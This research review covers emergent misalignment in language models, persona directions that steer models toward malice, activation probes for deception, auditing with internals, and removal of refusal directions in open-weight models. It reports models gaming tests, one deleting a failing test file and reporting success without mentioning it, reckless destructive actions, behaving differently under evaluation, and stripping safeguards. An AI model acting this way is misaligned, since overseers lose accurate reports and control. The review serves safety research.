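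The assistant-trained probe predicted the evil persona's task scores only modestly, with a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for 6% of the variation. A probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences would have done worse, because the two personas' scores had a correlation of −0.15. Probes also did best on the persona they were trained on, so the personas share only part of their representation of preferences.

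Steering gave a much clearer result. Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the tokens of the first task and subtracted it from those of the second. As steering went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99%, while a random direction had no effect. Under six other personas, the same vector raised the average from about 5% to 95%. It could also make the model choose a task that conflicted with its persona prompt, which is evidence that the direction represents more than obedience to that prompt.

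On open-ended questions, the vector made Gemma's answers more evil under the evil persona but not under the assistant persona. Testing it only on the assistant would miss this effect.

Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, the larger model. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, preference probes barely transferred between that persona and the assistant. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to fit its personas' preferences into a shared space, while a larger one can keep them separate. Fine-tuning may also change the representation in ways that a prompt does not. The researchers don't claim that their direction is unique, since several probes at right angles to one another could predict the assistant's choices.

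## Can one direction make a model broadly misaligned?

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then praised dictators, recommended crimes and gave other malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, although nobody had asked it to play a malicious character. The researchers used the term emergent misalignment for broad malicious behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

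The model didn't answer this way every time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that misaligned answers made up 20% of the samples on eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the misalignment disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it. Perhaps the model learns to act in general like the kind of assistant that would hand over such code without a warning. If it already has a direction for that character, fine-tuning would only need to increase activation along it.

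Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a direction in GPT-4o. They first showed that training data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. In eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, they trained separate models on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Both kinds of wrong answer caused misalignment in every area, while the correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned after training on harmful data, so that data must do more than remove the effects of safety training.

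Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers. It became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned other characters, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and carries much less information than an example answer, so the researchers suspect that training draws on a representation of misaligned behaviour that the model already has.

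### From 2.1 million latents to ten

To find out what the harmful training had changed, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on middle-layer activations of the GPT-4o base model. The SAE has 2.1 million latents, 64 of which are active for any one token.

The researchers used 44 questions that can draw out malicious answers to test GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning, and measured how much each latent's average activation rose. They averaged the increases over nine misaligned models, one trained on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong advice, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases. Latents are numbered by rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest increase.

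A latent's activation can rise without causing misalignment, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o along each of the 1,000 directions. They tested the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment at 15 strengths and, for each latent, kept the strongest setting at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten latents.

Latent #10 had the largest effect. The nine latents that had risen more than it did not make the final set, but #573, which had risen less, did. The size of a latent's increase is therefore a poor guide to how much misalignment it can cause.

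### The toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues named latent #10 "toxic persona" because of five findings:

- In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.
- In real chats, it is most active on jailbreaks and on passages that users had described as offensive.
- Among jailbreaks, it responds most to those that give the model a transgressive character to play. Its peak activation separates these from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93.
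- When steered along it, GPT-4o answers like a comically evil character. Offered one wish, it asks for unlimited control over the lives of all people.
- The words its direction most strongly promotes concern killing, attacks and executions.

The evidence that the latent represents something toxic is stronger than the evidence that it represents a persona. Offensive passages don't always involve a character, and a latent for cruel speech in general would fit most of these findings. The comparison between jailbreaks is the best evidence for a persona, because both groups of prompts are designed to get around the model's safeguards but only one describes a transgressive character in detail.

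Adding the latent's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in latent #10 also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in these experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such latents as an early warning of misalignment.

Another experiment helps explain why fine-tuning on bad advice would activate this latent more strongly. Steering the original model along the latent made the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset more probable and the correct answers in nearly every good-advice dataset less probable. Fine-tuning on bad advice can therefore reduce its error by activating the latent more strongly, which also changes the model's behaviour elsewhere. The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning reduces its error mainly in this way.

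The misalignment was easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of it, and training it on a similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. But after the health training, latent #10 was still more active than in the original model.

### Different latents, different misbehaviour

Latent #10 does not seem to be the only cause of misalignment. The researchers scored several kinds of misbehaviour separately to give each model a "misalignment profile", and no fine-tuned model's profile matched the one produced by steering GPT-4o along any single latent. Steering along latent #10 led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while steering along #31, a latent for sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors.

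The training sets also raised different latents and led to different behaviour.

| Training data | Latents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously wrong advice | Sarcasm and satire (#31), sarcasm in fiction (#55) | More satirical or absurd answers |
| Subtly wrong advice | Understatement (#249) | Fewer absurd answers and illegal recommendations |
| Insecure code | The most distinctive pattern | More talk of control and privacy violations, fewer incorrect answers |

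The link between sarcasm latents and absurd answers makes sense, but the evidence for it comes from one training run per dataset. The ten latents also may not be ten separate causes, because their directions are more similar to each other than those of random latents are, especially among the four related to sarcasm. Some of them may therefore act through the same later computation.

### Does the persona exist before the harmful training?

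Wang and colleagues found their latents by comparing models before and after harmful training. Nadaf instead fixed a set of directions in advance, using Qwen2.5 14B. The model processed the same response after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflects who is supposed to be speaking. Nadaf used many such differences to compute a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sport and code.

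The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 means identical. Random four-dimensional subspaces of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space would have an overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the measured overlap is 657 times the chance level. Subspaces for writing style, which Nadaf built in a similar way, overlapped even more, at 0.801, so high overlap isn't unique to persona. But the persona subspace overlapped little with the style subspace (0.182), which suggests that it doesn't just capture tone.

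The causal tests are stronger evidence. Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of equal dimension left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised misaligned answers from zero to as much as 45.4%. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

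However, the model from which Nadaf removed the subspace also failed to learn the narrow task. The share of its answers that gave bad advice on the subject it was trained on fell from 90.2% to zero. The intervention may therefore have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all, not just its tendency to become one on every subject. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so the fine-tuned model may also have other ways of producing it.

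Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of the security-course framing. Models trained on the security-course version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for plain insecure code. At the first training step, the plain version pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers, but the trained models' answers didn't show that difference.

The subspace existed before the harmful training, but it came from a chat model, so it may have formed after pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found "evil" vectors early in another model's pretraining, which makes an early origin plausible.

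### Testing candidate latents in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the SAE search in four open-weight models, using a better comparison. They compared each model trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with one trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. They then chose 25 to 39 latents per model from those that differed most, selecting ones whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or similar themes. The table gives the highest rates of misaligned answers. For steering, they counted only settings with at most 10% incoherent answers.

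| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Strongest latent | Highest rate from steering (%) | Highest rate from fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1 | 35.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3 | 24.6 |

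In total, 25 of the 126 candidates (20%) caused misalignment. Random latents from the same pool almost never did. In Gemma 2, the highest misalignment rate averaged 0.06% for random latents and 4.63% for the candidates. As in GPT-4o, how much a latent's activation had risen did not predict its effect.

The strongest latent in Gemma 3 resembles OpenAI's toxic persona, but others are quite different. In response to the same question, the three strongest latents in Gemma 2 produced a fantasy of being worshipped by the whole world, rules about how men and women should behave, and calls for mass mobilisation. Most of the effective latents shared a theme of pursuing power and control, which connects them more loosely than a single evil character would.

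The latents that caused the most misalignment weren't always the best at removing it. Subtracting the strongest latents in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to restore good behaviour across the three subjects, although subtracting another Gemma 2 latent reduced misalignment to about 1%. Strengthening latents that harmful training had suppressed could work just as well. In the medical Llama model, strengthening a latent for statements about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve losing part of the assistant character as well as gaining something malicious, which fits the idea of an Assistant Axis.

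Vetter and colleagues then looked for web pages that strongly activated 23 of the effective latents. Fine-tuning on these pages raised the corresponding latent's activation in 21 cases. For three of the latents, they also turned pages into question-and-answer pairs while keeping the human-written content. Training on these pairs made at most 4.6% of answers misaligned, and at that setting 32% were incoherent. When they instead trained on new answers that a language model wrote from the same pages, up to 10.8% of answers were misaligned, and only 5% were incoherent at that setting. So a rise in a relevant latent doesn't guarantee misalignment, and the form of the training data also matters. Wang and colleagues likewise found less than 1% misalignment after training on human-written data, excluding models that had become incoherent.

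Directions that cause misalignment can also be found without an SAE. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a narrowly fine-tuned model on the same prompts. Steering with the resulting directions caused broad misalignment in several model families, though its severity varied considerably with model size and layer.

### Do misaligned models share a mechanism?

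These steering studies all found that one direction can be enough to make a model misaligned. They do not establish whether models trained on different harmful data depend on the same direction.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, trained on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice respectively. For each version, they found a direction by subtracting the mean activation on aligned responses from the mean on misaligned ones. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the misaligned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the activation towards that direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three ranked in the top five for all three versions.

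Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sport. Replacing the outputs of random heads in the same layers gave rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. The outputs of the three shared heads in one model could also partly substitute for those in another. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, especially for finance and sport. However, the heads aren't the whole mechanism, and the generation test used only nine questions.

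All three of these training sets consist of advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added insecure code to the comparison and found much less in common. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%.

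The format of the training data may explain some of the difference. When Li and colleagues kept the content but rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%.

These results appear to conflict with the GPT-4o study, in which latent #10 rose after training on insecure code as well as on bad advice. But two models can share an important component even when their overall directions are almost perpendicular. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a part of length 3 specific to that model, all at right angles. The cosine similarity is then

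1 / (√10 · √10) = 0.1

The shared part could still be what causes the misalignment. An SAE might isolate it, while a difference in means would mix it with everything else that changed. That possibility doesn't explain why ablating the insecure-code direction made the medical model worse. A comparison with random directions would help show whether that effect is related to misalignment.

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, and that the model is not adopting an evil persona. The closer a question was to the harmful training data in the original model's activation space, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. That figure uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the best layer for each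 model, so the relationship for individual questions is probably weaker.

When a system prompt told the models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against the persona account. But the correlation varied widely between models. It was −0.66 in OLMo, about the same as after harmful fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma 3. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against an evil persona in some models than in others.

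Misaligned models also differ in how they describe themselves. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained versions of Qwen2.5 32B on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one, but when given ten attempts at each test question, they gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions. The legal and security datasets are also advice, so a difference between advice and code can't explain this split.

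In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles within each model. Probes for each property also worked on the other models. Different kinds of harmful training may therefore share a representation of harmful behaviour without producing the same character.

### A malicious character or a loss of character?

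Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training may also make a model worse at telling characters apart, alongside any shift towards a malicious persona. They had four large models play 100 ordinary characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and answer 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. They compared the original models with versions trained on insecure or secure code.

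After training on insecure code, the characters gave more extreme answers. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, while training on secure code raised it to 48%. The characters also answered repeated questions less consistently. Their consistency score fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of that loss comes from fine-tuning in general. The models showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

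The internal evidence is weaker. Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3 235B's activations at the end of prompts for 1,000 characters and estimated how many dimensions the differences between characters occupied. In the last layer, training on insecure code reduced this number by 10.5% from the original model, about 7 percentage points more than training on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point.

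Adding the same vector to every character's activation wouldn't change the number of dimensions, so a uniform shift towards a malicious persona can't explain the drop by itself. But this holds only at the layer where the shift occurs. A vector added in the middle of the model could cause later layers to compress the differences between characters, and the drop was clearest in the final layers. Steering an untrained copy along a toxic persona direction and counting the dimensions again would test whether this happens.

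The models' own moral ratings are harder to explain as a simple switch of character. The original models rated care and fairness low when playing toxic characters, but most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, rated nearly every moral value highly, including these two. This agrees with Li and colleagues' view that emergent misalignment differs from prompting a model to act evil, though neither study rules out a malicious persona as part of the cause. Costa and Vicente suggest repeating the harmful training while forcing the model to keep its original role-play answers. If the model still became misaligned, a shift towards a harmful character would not require the collapse.

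## What can an auditor learn from these directions?

An auditor tries to find out whether a model misbehaves in ways that its developer has missed. Behavioural tests reveal only the behaviour that their questions draw out, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Activation directions are a second source of evidence. The auditor can check whether activations shift along a known direction, such as a persona vector, during training or use. They can also compare a model before and after training and look for directions that have changed, without deciding in advance which changes to look for.

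In OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent by comparing GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning, then monitored it in models trained on other data.

### A warning before behavioural tests fail

They got their best result by fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed insecure code with secure code, or subtly wrong health advice with correct advice. The models gave misaligned answers to the 44 test questions only when at least 25% of the health advice was wrong or at least 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona latent became substantially more active when 5% of either dataset was bad, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers at that level.

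The latent also responded to a different kind of misbehaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tasks by changing the tests, skipping them or writing in the expected results. The model scored 0% on the misalignment questions too. But compared with a model trained on honest solutions, it more often claimed results from tools it didn't have, removed safety checks that got in its way, and invented facts about events after its training data. Its toxic persona latent was more active than the comparison model's, though less active than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code.

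So a latent chosen for one kind of misbehaviour gave some warning of another, but it only roughly indicated what was wrong. Steering GPT-4o along it increased sabotage of safety checks and invented facts, but not false claims about tools. When Wang and colleagues repeated their before-and-after comparison on the cheating model, they found a "deception" latent that did increase those claims.

The 5% result is harder to interpret. If a model trained on 5% bad data is harmless, the latent has detected a problem with the data, and an alarm about the model would be false. Before setting an alarm that sensitive, an auditor would need to know how much the latent's activation changes during many kinds of harmless training, and these experiments covered only a few.

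### Why that audit was easy

Wang and colleagues give four reasons why their task was simpler than a realistic audit:

1. They already knew what the misbehaviour was.
2. It was easy to measure. A grading model could recognise it, it appeared without much sampling, and Betley and colleagues had already written questions that drew it out.
3. The fine-tuning was brief, so the activations stayed similar enough for an ordinary SAE to describe them. Longer training might require other tools.
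4. The training data was narrow and the misbehaviour blatant, so the relevant latents were probably among the largest changes.

Wang and colleagues partly removed the first advantage. They ranked the latents again using only activations on the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment questions, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still came in the top 100 of 2.1 million. An auditor could read through 100 latents, but would need a test for the harm to find out by steering which of them cause it. Wang and colleagues also cite an auditing exercise in which some teams used SAEs to find a problem nobody had described to them and traced it to the training data. That is better evidence that the approach can work on unknown misbehaviour.

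### Do probes work in new settings?

To monitor a direction while a model is in use, an auditor needs a probe that works on text unlike its training data. Bajwa and Poesio measured how well probes do this in Llama 3.1 8B for deception, sycophancy and recognition of high-stakes situations. They built five probes for each behaviour, and the table gives the best AUROC of the five.

| Behaviour | Training examples | Held-out examples of the same kind | New setting | AUROC in the new setting |
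|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | True facts after an order to be honest or deceptive | 1.000 | AI Liar: same reply, but the situation makes it honest or deceptive | 0.992 |
| Deception | As above | 1.000 | Roleplaying: characters with a reason to lie, with different honest and deceptive replies | 0.706 |
| High stakes | Single invented messages | 0.996 | Real conversations with several turns | 0.774 |
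| Sycophancy | Replies to a professor's beliefs about facts | 0.976 | The same exchange about arithmetic | 0.879 |

The near-perfect scores in the third column would poorly predict performance on other data. The probes did best when the new data had the same form as the training data, as in AI Liar, where the honest and deceptive versions have identical replies. AI Liar also has only 54 examples. The best probe differed between datasets, with a difference in means doing best on AI Liar and logistic regression on Roleplaying, and an auditor would have to choose a probe without seeing the answers. The best single probe scored 0.722 on the two sets pooled together.

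The sycophancy score of 0.879 on the arithmetic set may mostly reflect detection of agreement with the user. In the training data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agree with a user who is right. A probe that detected only agreement would rank every sycophantic reply above the 71% that disagree and tie with the 29% that agree, for an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic set has a similar mix, 0.879 is barely better than this probe would score. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not test for this shortcut.

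Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size explains why earlier probes did better than theirs, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying in a 70B model. Size probably isn't a sufficient explanation, because in a direct comparison they cite for high-stakes probes, the score rose only from 0.887 in an 8B model to 0.916 in a 70B one. On the real conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's attention-based probe scored 0.755, while the earlier study's 70B version scored about 0.96.

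When Bajwa and Poesio used the same directions to steer the model towards deception, it became more likely to say that an assistant in a transcript was being deceptive, but its own replies hardly changed. On AI Liar, a judge's deception score moved by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. An auditor who steers a model and then questions it may therefore learn how it judges transcripts but very little about how it would act.

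Mahadik and Skapars found that probes transferred better when built on directions from role play. These probes use only three numbers per activation, its "persona coordinates" along three such directions. They tested the probes on five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, mainly in Llama 3.2 3B. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had transferred worst, but some probes became worse at recognising new examples from their own dataset. That seems a good trade for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect.

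The sycophancy datasets formed two groups. Transfer was good within each group but poor between them, and the coordinates helped most with transfer between the groups. A combined set of deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes for one behaviour detect the other. The evidence is thin because the test sets contain only 22 to 201 examples, and an AUROC of 0.7 measured on 22 examples has a standard error of about 0.11.

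### How many alarms would be real?

The usefulness of a probe's alarms depends on how common the misbehaviour is, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will raise about 11 alarms per 1,000 responses, and about 1 of them will be correct. The table applies the same probe to 100,000 responses.

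| Deceptive responses | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1% |

Most test sets resemble the first row, with about as many deceptive examples as honest ones. A deployed model is hopefully closer to the last row, where deception is rarer.

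The probe in this example is also better than most of the probes above. If scores for honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of equal width, a probe needs an AUROC of about 0.998 to catch 95% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At the same false-alarm rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.992 would catch about 86%, and one with 0.706 would catch about 6%.

Mahadik and Skapars note that developers mostly use a probe that needs little compute as a first filter, then pass what it flags to a classifier that needs more. In the 1-in-1,000 case, a second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones. This assumes the two checks' errors are independent. If both flag fiction as deception, the second removes far fewer false alarms.

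Comparing whole models is easier than judging single responses, because the auditor can average over many responses. Wang and colleagues could even separate their misaligned models from the aligned ones by the toxic persona latent's activation on a single prompt. Averaging works when a change affects most responses, but it would hide deception that occurs in only one response in 10,000.

### Do activations reveal more than the answers?

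Reading activations takes access and effort, so it matters whether an auditor learns more from them than from the model's output. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found that this is mostly not the case. In 12 models of 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, they used 50 labelled questions to compute the difference in mean activations between correct and incorrect answers. They then chose the option furthest along this direction and compared it with the model's choice among lettered options.

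On three tests of knowledge (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU), the direction did worse than the model's own choice in all 36 combinations of model and test, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. After calibration on 200 questions, it still trailed by 8.2 to 12.8 points. But in 34 of the 36 cases it beat a different baseline, which picks the answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability. Anyone who had tried only that baseline would have concluded that the activations contained a lot of hidden knowledge.

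The exception was TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, where the direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. But a direction computed from the answers alone kept 96% of the accuracy, so most of the advantage seems to come from recognising true statements. The advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5 14B, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that larger models' outputs catch up with the direction.

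A model can also appear to be hiding knowledge when the threshold between its "yes" and "no" answers is badly placed. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the amount by which the model's score for "yes" exceeded its score for "no" already separated them with an AUROC of 0.887.

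If that margin is typically 6 for valid conclusions and 4 for invalid ones, the model always answers yes, because both numbers are above 0. Moving the threshold from 0 to 5 separates the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. A correction of this kind, fitted on other problems, raised the real model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to its activations. In the 8B model, the probe scored 0.989 and the margin 0.980, so the probe could add almost nothing.

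Other measured gains from activations are similarly small. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding activations to information from the output raised the AUROC for spotting errors on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 in a Qwen model and 0.060 in a Llama model. On a second task the gains were at most 0.004, but spotting errors from the output alone was already so accurate that little improvement was possible.

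Kazei offers a reason to expect directions to help an auditor more with a model's decisions than with its honest mistakes. A model decides whether to decline a question, so its activations must contain that decision, but they need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world. In Qwen3 1.7B, activations improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less over predictions from the question alone, which was within the noise.

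In contrast, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on activations often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. This worked even when the training data contained no labels for the statistic being estimated. However, the paper compared the linear model with written answers, and Villuri and colleagues' experiment shows that output probabilities can contain much information that written answers leave out.

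Activations do seem to help auditors detect deliberate concealment, the case they care about most. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) took a direction from questions that a model answered honestly and applied it to questions about hazardous subjects on which the model was hiding its knowledge. The direction identified the correct option 89.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% for questions whose answers the model didn't know. Each question had more than two options, so the direction couldn't succeed just by rejecting the model's false answer. In a model trained to forget the hazardous material, the direction did no better than on unknown questions, although a control confirmed that the method still worked. An auditor could use this difference to tell whether a model is hiding knowledge or lacks it.

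### What laboratories do before release

Anthropic already uses directions in this way. In the April 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. The researchers built three vectors from pairs of matched prompts. One represents recognising a test, another represents knowing that someone is monitoring the output, and the third comes from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when observed. During automated audits, the researchers subtracted each vector at a tenth of the typical length of an activation, about the most they could use without damaging the text.

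With these vectors suppressed, an early version of the model was less likely to mention being tested and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted help with misuse. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Overall, the model still misbehaved less often than two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did without steering. Control vectors from neutral sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station, had modest or insignificant effects.

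Suppressing the vectors is a useful way to check a test result. If it had produced a very different model, the ordinary audit would have been worth little. But the increase in cooperation with misuse may not come entirely from test awareness. Requests that look like tests often also look suspicious, so the vectors may contain some general wariness, and removing that would make any model more compliant.

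Later system cards rely more on reading activations. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal state indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses analysis of the model's internals as one check on its alignment assessment. It also describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, an ability that would give auditors more reason to look at activations.

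For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how clearly awareness of being tested had shaped a choice the model made. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. The objection is fair, because a model could notice a test and still act as it otherwise would have. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use but that the effects on behaviour were modest. Repeating the April steering experiment on each new model would help estimate the effect.

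### When a direction stays quiet

A direction that shows no change is reassuring only if it would have changed in a model that misbehaves. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden misbehaviour, and the direction becomes more active in 80% of such models and in 5% of harmless ones. If the auditor sees no increase in activity, the chance of misbehaviour falls from 10% to 2.3%. If the direction becomes more active in only 30% of misbehaving models, the same result lowers the chance only to 7.6%.

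Researchers can estimate that detection rate only from misbehaviour they already know about. A new kind may depend on a direction that nobody has extracted, and even a familiar kind can arise through several mechanisms. For instance, when Nadaf removed the persona subspace from an already misaligned model, most of the misalignment remained.

The auditor may also be reading the wrong layer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) followed models as reinforcement learning taught them to answer allies truthfully and deceive rivals. By the end, a truth probe on the final layer had an AUROC of 0.000 on the answers to rivals, which means it ranked true and false in exactly the wrong order. In the middle layers, the truth remained readable throughout training, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 1.000. A likely explanation is that when a model is honest, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give. Training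 a probe on honest answers doesn't separate the two, so near the output the probe may track what the model is about to say rather than what is true.

Anthropic met a similar problem while examining Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never wrote about grading, but a tool that translates activations into words described concern about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens. When the model deleted the file, an SAE latent for knowingly breaking rules activated, but the SAE showed none for awareness of a grader.

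Anthropic trusts the first tool here and suspects that the SAE was too small to learn the relevant latent. Some of the descriptions may reflect the prompt, since the task's instructions mentioned that most of the reward came from passing the tests. Anthropic did not test whether the awareness affected the model's behavior.

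## What do single directions imply for safeguards in open-weight models?

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone who downloads it can read and change its activations. Refusal is the behaviour most exposed to such changes. Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the weights can permanently remove a refusal direction, so the altered model needs no further intervention while it runs. They estimated that this would cost less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model.

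Refusal training alone therefore does not prevent misuse by someone who has the weights. Barez and colleagues describe the argument that safety fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses a model's abilities without removing them. That would explain why ablating the refusal direction barely changed most benchmark scores.

Users of a hosted model, by contrast, send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so they can attempt a jailbreak but can't reach the activations. The developer can also screen requests and answers with separate classifiers, close accounts, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after it proved excessively sycophantic. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight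 model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it doesn't control the existing copies.

Hosting is not complete protection. Some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way too.

### How much risk does this add?

Arditi and colleagues concede that their method makes it slightly easier to undo refusal, but argue that it doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights because fine-tuning could already do the same. Later evidence supports them. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned five models on only ten harmful examples each, after which the models gave harmful answers to between 68% and 79% of the requests in three safety tests. A method that needs no harmful examples therefore doesn't save much effort if fine-tuning needs only ten.

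There is a case against this view, though it rests on general facts about open models rather than a direct reply to the 2024 paper. The method needs no training and no examples of harmful answers, so people who would have struggled with both can use it. One skilled person can also share the modified model with everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have had their safeguards deliberately disabled, and nobody can recall them. The judgment also dates from 2024, when models were less capable. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models only 6 to 12 months behind the best hosted ones, whose developers have warned that these models are approaching dangerous levels of capability.

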